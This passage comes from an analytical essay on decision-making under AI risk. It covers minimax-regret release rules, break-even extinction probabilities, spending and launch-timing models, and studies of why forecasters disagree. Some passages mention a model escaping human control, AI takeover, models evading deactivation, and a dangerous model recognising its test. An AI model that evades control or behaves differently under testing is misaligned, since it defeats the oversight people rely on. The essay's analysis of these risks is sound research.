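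Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, discuss a more striking case that Stoye raised earlier. In a medical trial, 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the old treatment and 99 of 100 on the new one. Almost anyone would choose the new treatment, but the minimax-regret rule, with no restriction on the recovery rates, chooses the old one. The rule compares how far recoveries exceed half the patients in each group, which is 50 for the old treatment and 49 for the new.

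Any minimax-regret rule is also the best rule for some prior, so they propose checking whether that prior still looks reasonable after the data are in. In the medical trial it doesn't, because every prior that supports the rule puts the difference between the recovery rates at about 2 percentage points, while the data show a difference of 44. In the AI example, the prior behind the cut-off still looks reasonable. It is 12.6%, and a score of −0.3 lowers it to 1.1%, which is well inside the range of credible posteriors, so someone could sensibly believe it and release the system.

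A company can deal with the disagreement by publishing its cut-off before the test and keeping to it. But *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) points out that a minimax-regret guarantee applies to the procedure on average over possible samples, and doesn't show how good the recommendation from the actual sample is. The average matters more to a regulator who tests hundreds of systems than to a company with one model to release. Lim and Park propose planning from the start with the rule the evaluator will want to use after seeing the data. In the example, this means a cut-off of −0.60, which withholds 73% of safe systems instead of 49%.

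### Lotteries and partial release

The after-the-fact calculation assumed that the company had to either release or withhold the system. If it can also decide by lottery, the minimax-regret choice is a lottery. After the score of −0.3, withholding the system with 72% probability and releasing it otherwise lowers the largest regret from 0.99 to 0.71. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, find that random choice can be optimal in both the before and after versions of the problem, and that the two versions generally have different solutions whether or not randomizing is allowed.

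In the running example, an evaluator who plans ahead doesn't need a lottery. A small change in the cut-off produces a small change in the error rates, so some cut-off makes the regrets at the two ends equal. *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework* (Song, Dulek and Gezici, 2025) shows more generally that, under certain conditions, rules without a lottery are enough when the evidence has zero probability of landing exactly on the threshold.

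When a benchmark has a limited number of possible results, the Bayes risk curve has corners instead of bending smoothly. On Kaur's 520-prompt benchmark, for example, the evaluator can withhold every model or release only those with no harmful answers, but cannot set a cut-off between the two. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues show that, at such a corner, choosing randomly between the two neighboring rules can equalize the regrets when neither rule does so alone. With priors from 0.38% to 50% and a cost ratio of 50, the evaluator should randomly release about one in nineteen of the models that give no harmful answers and withhold all the others. This lowers the largest regret only from 0.81 to 0.77, which hardly seems enough to justify having to explain random release decisions to the public.

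Instead of using the lottery, doctors and governments can treat only a fraction of people. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, summarize work by the economist Charles Manski showing that when data can't settle which treatment is better, the minimax-regret policy is to give each treatment to part of the population. This diversifies the risk, since a mistake then affects only some people.

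Kitagawa and colleagues also find a reason for treating only a fraction of people when there is no such ambiguity. Suppose a new treatment succeeds in 100 cases and fails in 99, and success and failure count equally. Under the usual rule, the planner would treat everyone, but would treat nobody if one of those successes had been a failure. If the planner instead minimizes the square of regret, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, the best policy is to treat 54% of people, or 46% if that one success had been a failure. In another of their examples, the usual rule has a 16% chance of the largest possible regret, while the squared version has only a 1.4% chance of coming close to it. However, the squared version has a higher average regret, 0.21 instead of 0.16.

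A company could imitate this by releasing a model to a random 28% of its customers after the score of −0.3, instead of releasing it to everyone with a probability of 28%. The two are equivalent in theory, though Aradillas Fernández and colleagues note that they might not be in practice. If the danger is something like bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, and a partial release limits it. If the danger is that the model escapes human control, a single copy may be enough, so a partial release could do as much harm as a full one if the model is dangerous and bring less benefit if it is safe.

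## Does the gap between superforecasters and experts change real decisions?

A disagreement over priors changes a decision only if the break-even probability lies between the two priors. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, so their disagreement matters only for policies with a break-even probability between those figures.

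Three decisions can be checked this way: which risk should get extra money, how much a country should spend on AI safety, and whether anyone should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. All three concern the whole world, so world-level priors apply without being converted into priors for a single AI system.

### Which risk should get the next dollar?

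Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports how the tournament's superforecasters and experts would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a budget of $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on catastrophic risks. Both groups answered once before the tournament and once after it. They gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk than to AI.

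If a dollar cuts every risk by the same proportion, it should go to AI when AI is a more probable cause of extinction than the next largest risk. The superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%. If that is the break-even probability, the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts for AI are both well above it. Both groups should therefore give AI priority, even though their forecasts differ eightfold.

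The agreement holds if the goal is to prevent extinction, but not if it is to prevent a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. For that catastrophe, the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons 4% and AI 2.13%, while the experts gave AI 12%. The break-even probability of 4% lies between the two groups' estimates for AI, so a superforecaster should fund nuclear safety first and an expert should fund AI safety first.

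AI's lead over nuclear war as an extinction risk is also less secure than it appears from the medians. The 16 superforecasters who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave extinction from AI a median of 0.088%, barely above the 0.074% for nuclear war.

### Does precision matter above 1%?

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, an online forum post, argues that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century is enough to make AI the most important such risk, because the others are all below 1%. It also argues that the list of worthwhile safety projects would be nearly the same at 1% as at 99%. The superforecasters don't accept the 1% figure, but they still rank AI first for extinction because they think the other risks are even smaller, so the post's conclusion about ranking holds under their estimates too.

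A commenter who works on prioritization replied that they would value a credible figure more than billions of dollars for reducing risk, because such figures determine budgets and can even determine whether an intervention does good or harm.

The commenter is right about budgets if spending removes a fixed proportion of the risk. A program that cuts the risk by a tenth lowers the probability of extinction by 0.3 percentage points if the risk is 3%, but by only 0.038 points if it is 0.38%, so it is worth about eight times as much in the first case. The post's author replied that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% makes the expected future ten times better, as does cutting it from 99% to 90%. That's wrong for the first cut, which raises the chance of survival only from 90% to 99%. The starting level wouldn't matter if a program removed a fixed number of percentage points, as both of these cuts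 do, but it's hard to see how a program could remove nine points from a risk of 0.38%.

Suppose racing to build advanced AI doubles the risk of an accident that causes extinction, but prevents a 10% chance that a hostile rival dominates the world. Someone who thinks domination is a tenth as bad as extinction should race only if the accident risk without racing is below 1%. With the superforecasters' prior of 0.38% they should race, and with the experts' prior of 3% they shouldn't. If they think domination is half as bad as extinction, the threshold rises to 5%, and they should race with either prior.

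Another commenter pointed out that people don't agree on the order of magnitude, and the post's author conceded that it would be better to say "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" doesn't matter. The tournament's two groups are almost an order of magnitude apart, so the revised claim no longer applies to their dispute.

### How much should a country spend?

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't think anyone showed that 4% was the right amount.

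Being willing to pay isn't enough, because the money might achieve nothing. Jones therefore models how well it works. Society spends on safety for T years, after which extinction either happens or doesn't. If society spends nothing, the probability of extinction is δ. Unlimited spending would remove a share φ of that risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove a share ξ of the removable part. Write L for the value of the life people would still have ahead of them, measured in years of consumption. Spending nothing is best if

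ξ × T × φ × δ × L < 1

The first two factors measure how effective the spending is, and the product of the last three is the value of the lives it could save. At Jones's baseline, ξ and φ are both 0.5, T is 10 years, L is about 120 and δ is 1%. The left side is then 3, so society should spend, and the best amount is 15.8% of GDP every year. If the risk is 0.5%, the best amount is still 8.3%.

Setting the left side to 1 gives a break-even probability of 1/(0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 120), or 0.33% over ten years. The formula uses ξ × T, which is 5, as an approximation of −T ln(1 − ξ), which is 6.9. Using the exact term lowers the break-even probability to 0.24%.

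The tournament's figures cover 78 years. If the yearly risk is constant, the median superforecaster's 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% per decade, and the median expert's 3% is about 0.39%. The break-even probability is between these two decade figures under either version of the formula. A country using the superforecaster's estimate should therefore spend nothing on reducing the risk, while Jones's exact equation implies spending about 5.6% of GDP under the expert's estimate, or roughly $1.7 trillion a year for the United States.

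The yearly risk is unlikely to be constant, and the forecasters didn't think it was. The experts put the risk of extinction at 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050. Spreading the increase evenly over the twenty years between gives a risk of about 0.33% for the ten years from the end of 2026, which would justify spending about 3.9% of GDP. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives a risk of about 0.01%. The two groups still disagree about whether to spend anything, but the experts' estimate is now much closer to the threshold at which spending is justified.

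The answer is still unclear with newer forecasts. The median expert on the 2026 LEAP panel gave a 2% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is about 0.8% per decade. Jones's model counts expected deaths, so spending is justified under this forecast only if such a catastrophe would kill, on average, at least about 30% of people.

Jones's best-known result is that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most scenarios. He ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, and the best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%. In the published chapter, Jones says a little more cautiously that such spending "can be justified" in most of the scenarios.

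However, the simulations draw the ten-year risk evenly from 0% to 2%, or a similar range for periods of other lengths. The superforecasters' 0.05% would be in the bottom 3% of that range, and the experts' 0.39% in the bottom fifth. So the 65% partly reflects a prior that is higher than either group's, and a superforecaster wouldn't find it persuasive.

Assumptions about how well spending reduces risk and how much future people count can matter more than the choice of prior. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the break-even probability rises to about 1.6%, and neither group's estimate would justify spending. Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations, but one variant adds a future population as large as today's, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average adult. This triples the loss from extinction and lowers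 the break-even probability to between 0.08% and 0.11%. With a future population about twice today's size, even the superforecasters' 0.05% would justify spending under the exact formula.

The tournament's dispute changes the answer under Jones's baseline assumptions about values and the effectiveness of safety spending, so a government that accepts them should care a lot about which group is right. A government that thinks safety spending barely works, or that cares strongly about future generations, may not need to.

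*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that even at a very low estimate like Yann LeCun's, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI. But this figure is the value of eliminating the risk completely, whether or not money could do that. The calculation also assumes that AI has already taken over, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. In the paper's own illustration of LeCun's view, a takeover has only a 0.5% chance of happening. The 10% therefore applies once a takeover is certain, and is little guide to what someone with LeCun's prior should pay now.

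### What risk is worth taking to launch?

A decision to launch needs a different probability, the chance of disaster if the AI is built. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants how likely human extinction would be by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. They defined this as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or that transformed the world as profoundly. Hadshar gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The question didn't require AI to be the cause of extinction, but these figures suit a launch decision better than 0.38% and 3%.

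In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers when society should continue with rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In one hypothetical scenario, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Summarizing the results in slides from August 2025, Jones says society should accept a risk of up to 33% if utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of consumption is worth the same amount. If people are more risk averse, with a coefficient of 2 or 3 instead of 1, the limit drops to 2% or less.

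The limit drops because a more risk-averse person gains less and less from extra consumption. With a coefficient above 1, there is a ceiling on how good wealth can make a year of life, so someone who is already comfortable would risk a lot for a small gain. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of living longer, because avoiding death from cancer and avoiding death from AI are the same kind of benefit. If AI also halved ordinary mortality, even people with a coefficient of 3 should accept a risk of about 25%.

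The working-paper version, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows how this works with a risk that continues for as long as the AI runs. Society should keep running it while

value of a year of life < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. For an average American today it is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10, so the AI should run until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth 10. With log utility this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk reaches 33%. With a coefficient of 2, it takes 4.5 years and the total risk is 4%.

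If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5, and society should never start. The break-even risk for starting is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year, whatever the risk aversion. The experts' unconditional estimate of 3% by 2100 is about 0.04% a year, so both tournament groups are far below that break-even risk. Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is much closer to it, at just over 1% a year.

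### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner compare a world where AI never takes over and consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one where AI does take over. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies immediately. Otherwise, people enjoy much faster growth forever. The table gives the highest probability of immediate extinction that society should accept, with a 3% discount rate on future welfare.

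| Coefficient of risk aversion | 5% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 (log utility) | 8.7% | 20% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.0009% | 0.0012% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient of 1.5 and growth of 30%, which gives a limit on acceptable risk of 0.28%. One passage in their text prints this as 0.0028%, but their table and later discussion support 0.28%. The two tournament groups' conditional estimates, 1% and 6%, are both above this limit, so neither group should launch. With log utility, the limit is 45% and both groups should launch.

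Risk aversion isn't the only reason for the low limit. With a coefficient of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, their formula for the highest acceptable risk simplifies to

20.25k/(33.33 − 5.56k), where k = 1/√C

C is today's consumption divided by the subsistence level, at which their model treats being alive as no better than being dead. The 0.28% implies that C is about 47,000, as do the entries for the other coefficients. People that far above subsistence have almost nothing to gain from growth. In Jones's terms, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption instead of 6.

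If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, C is 16 and the formula gives 16%, so both groups should launch. The choice between 0.28% and 16% does not depend on how dangerous AI is, yet it changes the limit by a factor of more than 50, while the groups' conditional forecasts differ by a factor of six. Growiec and Prettner call this way of valuing extinction "uncharted territory" and advise caution about the results.

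Their paper also shows that an unconditional forecast may reveal little about the risk of a launch. They illustrate how someone could arrive at the superforecasters' 0.38% by assuming a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 10% chance that it then takes over, and a 19% chance that a takeover ends in doom. Someone with these beliefs would be relaxed about the century as a whole but should be very worried about an AI that was about to take over.

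### Now, later or never?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also reaches a very high limit, based on longer life instead of faster growth. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching with risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone alive today will otherwise die anyway. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would let medicine keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

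(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Discounting also makes a large difference. At 3% a year, the distant centuries count for little, and the same comparison gives a limit of 44%.

These limits apply only if the alternative is never to launch. A more realistic alternative is to wait while researchers make the AI safer, and Bostrom's next model allows for this. Write m₀ for the yearly risk of death now, m₁ for the risk after a successful launch, and r for the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. Setting Bostrom's optimal delay to zero shows that launching immediately is best only if the risk is below

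(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the danger by 5% a year, the limit below which society should launch now is 32%. If safety work halves the danger every year, the limit is 3.4%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. The disagreement then changes the decision, but not by much. Society should launch now at 1% and wait about ten months at 6%.

The limit also depends on how long a person has left to live. If the danger halves every year, someone with five years left should accept a risk of up to 22% to launch now, while someone with sixty years left should accept only 2.2%. An old and a young person who agree about the danger could therefore disagree more about launching than the two forecasting groups do.

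Bostrom then adds better quality of life, diminishing returns to longer life, and faster safety progress once researchers can study the finished system. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. In one version, nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and researchers learn about it through repeated tests. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

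### Objections to Bostrom's limit

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and only how long and how well they live, when many people also care whether humanity has a future. Haggstrom expects that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an issue Bostrom doesn't discuss.

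Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. The simple model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people. This illustrates the first objection, because anyone who cares about future generations would see an important difference between the two cases. In the second, the survivors could rebuild.

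Bostrom answers that the paper deliberately takes the perspective of existing people and leaves future generations to later work. The simple model shows when launching would raise life expectancy, and Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom anticipated this defense and calls the restriction a "deniability clause", arguing that authors are responsible for which calculations they choose to publish first.

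Whoever is right about that, the objection changes the limit a lot. Suppose extinction also destroys a future worth F life-years for each person alive today, and this future is equally secure if nobody launches. Adding F to every outcome in Bostrom's comparison where humanity survives gives a limit of 1,360/(1,400 + F). With 500 future lives of 80 years for each person alive today, F is 40,000 and the limit falls from 97% to 3.3%. With ten times as many future lives, the limit is about 0.3%, and neither group should support a launch.

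Governments may also launch because they fear that a rival will. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The model fixes the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and varies how bad each state thinks losing control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. If the states think losing control would be bad enough, pausing is in the interest of both.

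A change in the risk can offset a change in values, which is hidden when the risk is held fixed. In the simplest case, a state is sure to win and gets nothing from pausing. At a 15% risk, it should pause if losing control is more than 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. This threshold rises to 32 times at the experts' prior of 3%, and to 262 times at the superforecasters' prior of 0.38%. A state with the superforecasters' prior would therefore need to consider losing control about eight times as bad, relative to winning, as a state with the experts' prior would before agreeing to a moratorium.

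### The break-even probabilities side by side

The table collects the main cases. For launching, the forecasts are the conditional ones of 1% and 6%.

| Decision | Main assumptions | Break-even probability | Superforecasters / experts | Does the gap change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund AI safety before nuclear safety | Aim is to prevent extinction | 0.074% by 2100 | 0.38% / 3% | No, both fund AI first |
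| Same | Aim is to prevent the death of a tenth of humanity | 4% by 2100 | 2.13% / 12% | Yes |
| Spend on AI safety | Jones's baseline | 0.24–0.33% per decade | 0.05% / 0.39% | Yes |
| Same | A year's GDP removes a tenth of the removable risk | 1.6% per decade | 0.05% / 0.39% | No, neither spends |
| Launch | Jones, log utility | 33% | 1% / 6% | No, both launch |
| Launch | Jones, risk aversion of 2 or 3 | 2% or less | 1% / 6% | Yes, if the limit is above 1% |
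| Launch | Jones, risk aversion of 3, mortality halves | 25% | 1% / 6% | No, both launch |
| Launch | Growiec and Prettner, log utility, 30% growth | 45% | 1% / 6% | No, both launch |
| Launch | Same, risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28% | 1% / 6% | No, neither launches |
| Launch | Same, with a year of life worth 6 years of consumption | 16% | 1% / 6% | No, both launch |
| Launch instead of never launching | Bostrom, no discounting | 97% | 1% / 6% | No, both launch |
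| Same | Bostrom, 3% discounting | 44% | 1% / 6% | No, both launch |
| Launch now instead of waiting | Bostrom, danger halves every year | 3.4% | 1% / 6% | Yes, by about ten months |

Whether to launch depends mostly on values. The break-even probability ranges from 0.0005% to almost 100%, depending on risk aversion, the value of a year of life, discounting and which people count, and it is seldom between 1% and 6%. A superforecaster and an expert who share the same values will therefore usually agree about whether to launch, while two experts with the same forecast may disagree if their values differ.

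Priors matter more once the most worried researchers are included. Five of the limits in the table are between 6% and 50%, so someone who shares Irving's estimate of about 50% should refuse a launch that the median expert would accept with the same values. For launching superintelligence, the most important dispute to settle is between the typical expert and the most worried ones.

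## Is the disagreement about priors, evidence or costs?

People who disagree about releasing a model may hold different priors, read the test result differently, or put different costs on the two possible mistakes. The threshold rule shows how these differences combine. Withholding is better when the prior odds, the likelihood ratio and the cost ratio multiply to more than 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

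log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio) + log(cost ratio) > 0

A tenfold difference in one term therefore has the same effect on the decision as a tenfold difference in another, and differences in opposite directions can cancel. The table shows this for four imaginary advisers who have all seen the evaluator's test score of 0.5. The figures in parentheses are base-10 logarithms, so each unit is a factor of ten.

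| Adviser | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Cost ratio | Sum | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% (−0.6) | 0.37 (−0.4) | 50 (+1.7) | +0.7 | Withhold |
| Ben | 3% (−1.5) | 1 (0) | 150 (+2.2) | +0.7 | Withhold |
| Carla | 3% (−1.5) | 0.37 (−0.4) | 50 (+1.7) | −0.2 | Release |
| Dev | 3% (−1.5) | 0.37 (−0.4) | 500 (+2.7) | +0.8 | Withhold |

Ana and Ben both think that releasing the model has about 4.6 times the expected cost of withholding it, but for different reasons. Ana starts out more worried than Ben, but the test result mildly reassures her. Ben ignores the result because he suspects a dangerous model would recognize the test, and he puts the cost of a miss at three times Ana's figure. Their agreement is fragile because Ana would release the model if she adopted Ben's prior and kept her other views. Two more independent scores of 0.5 would also change her decision, but not Ben's.

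Carla and Dev agree that the probability of danger is now 1.1%, and differ only over costs, by a factor of ten. More testing can't reduce that difference, but it can lead them to the same decision. Both would release the model if the likelihood ratio of the new results were below 0.065, and both would withhold it if the ratio were above 0.65.

The advisers' recommendations alone don't show whether they disagree about priors, evidence or costs. Published forecasts don't show this either, because a forecast combines a prior with whatever evidence the forecaster has counted, and leaves out the costs.

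### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The most thorough attempt to find out why forecasters disagree about AI was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to locate the source of their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the 2022 tournament. The researchers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

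The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. Both groups read background material, debated on a forum, and held one-on-one video calls in which each person had to summarize the other's view. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the most worried skeptic's forecast (2%) was still below that of the least worried concerned participant (2.4%). Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said the reason was how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress, so the debate itself seems to have persuaded very few people.

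The two groups' final medians differ by a factor of about 200 in odds. If both groups faced the same decision and were going to see the same further evidence, the skeptics' cost ratio would have to be about 200 times the other group's to cancel that difference.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations: that the groups hadn't engaged with or understood each other's arguments, that they expected different things to happen by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they had different worldviews.

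They found little evidence that the disagreement came from misunderstanding, since each group could summarize most of the other's arguments well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed an important exception. When the skeptics summarized the concerned position, they left out its first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

### What each group would count as evidence

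To test the explanation about short-term expectations, the researchers asked participants how likely each of dozens of events was to happen by 2030, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. They used these estimates to calculate two measures. The value of information is how much a person should expect their uncertainty about catastrophe to fall, on a logarithmic scale, when they learn whether an event happened. The value of discrimination is how much learning this should reduce the disagreement between two people.

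Both measures are usually small. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and would move to 28% if an event with a 35% chance happened and to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of that person's uncertainty on average, yet this would have ranked among the more informative questions for the concerned group. Skeptics should expect to move even less. Someone at 0.1% whose beliefs are consistent can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%.

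The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median pair of opponents, one concerned and one skeptical, started 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer should on average close about 5% of that gap, or roughly one point. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned person would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly at all. The expected narrowing comes from a "no", which would reassure the concerned person.

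The answers also show how each group would interpret the evidence. Dividing a group's odds of catastrophe if an event happens by its initial odds gives an implied likelihood ratio, which the next table shows for the group medians. These ratios are rough because the median answers to different questions can come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: likelihood ratio | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: likelihood ratio |
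|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 1% | 10 | 25% | 1.0 |
| Major powers at war for a year | 2% | 2.0 | 11.5% | 2.0 |
| Median superforecaster gives extinction at least 5% | 5% | 10 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 1.0 | 20% | 0.19 |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 1.0 | 5% | 0.06 |
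| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two incidents | 0.25% | 13 | 5% | 0.6 |

The groups' prior odds differ by a factor of hundreds, but they agree about how much a war between major powers should change those odds. Both would double them, which would leave the ratio between the groups unchanged. For the other events, they disagree about the evidence as well as the priors. A theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would almost eliminate the concerned group's worry but wouldn't affect the median skeptic. Each group would also learn much more if people it already trusts changed their minds than if the other group's experts did.

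Some of these ratios are unstable. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question about deadly incidents, their median answer implied a ratio of 1.8, meaning that such incidents would make catastrophe more likely. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the ratio was 0.6, meaning that catastrophe would be less likely. Participants also disagreed within each group. Ten of the 22 said economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower the risk, and four said it would make no difference.

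### Slower and milder harm

The groups' answers were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider class of harms over a longer period. This class covers extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale, all caused by AI or its misuse.

| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
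| AI kills over 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Any harm in the wider class by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| Any harm in the wider class within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

The gap between the skeptics and the concerned participants narrows mostly because milder harms are included, and the longer period accounts for the rest. Both groups also think AI will probably surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The skeptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned at 88%. But the median concerned participant expects AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic doesn't expect this until 2450.

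Rosenberg and colleagues use these answers and the discussions to identify four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger.

The closeness of the 30% and 40% estimates matters less for a decision today than it might seem, because the skeptics expect most of the harm after 2100, which leaves people generations to prevent it. Someone could accept the 30% estimate and still sensibly release a model this year.

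### Different starting points

The remaining explanation was a difference in worldview. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the history of species, in which more intelligent species have often wiped out others. The skeptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for it to survive.

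One commenter on the institute's summary doubted that this is a general difference in worldview, arguing that if the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments only about AI, it may just be defending a favorite idea. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favors the other side. A third accepted this but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The project didn't test how the same people reason about other subjects, so its results can't show which of these views is right.

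The choice of historical comparison mainly affects the prior, while the conditional forecasts show differences over evidence. The project didn't measure cost ratios, but some remarks suggest that costs could lead people with different probabilities to agree on policy. One skeptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. That makes sense if the break-even probability is below 1%, which would put this skeptic on the same side of the threshold as much more worried people.

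The researchers chose the 22 participants for their disagreement and their ability to explain it, not to represent a larger group, so the results can't show how much of the wider public dispute has the same causes.

### Do skeptics just not know the arguments?

If skeptics haven't heard the main arguments for danger, the dispute is partly about evidence that one side hasn't considered. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people who work on or study AI. The 111 who responded rated their familiarity with several technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI risk. They then read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

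Many respondents didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. For instance, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on. About the same idea, 21% knew it well or fairly well, but the abstract mistakenly gives that figure as the share who had heard of it.

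People who knew the term were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship, so they may have learned the term because they were already worried. The readings had no clear effect. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. That may be true of some respondents, but unfamiliarity can't explain the views of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, who spent weeks on the arguments and ended at 0.12%.

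In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are consistent if those respondents think the probability is low but the possible loss is very large.

### Arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied what people say in public instead of running a survey or debate. They used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The models broke each argument into premises and labeled each premise as a definition, fact, forecast, causal claim or value judgment.

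The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by different speakers, which gave 9,182 pairs, and had the models find where each pair conflicted. They were most interested in "root" conflicts, which wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled their other differences. On average, 40.1% of these were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about values. Forecasts were more than twice as common among the conflicts as among the premises, while current facts were only half as common.

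Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. But language models also judged where two arguments conflict, which is harder. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. Podcast guests may also argue differently in public from how they reason in private.

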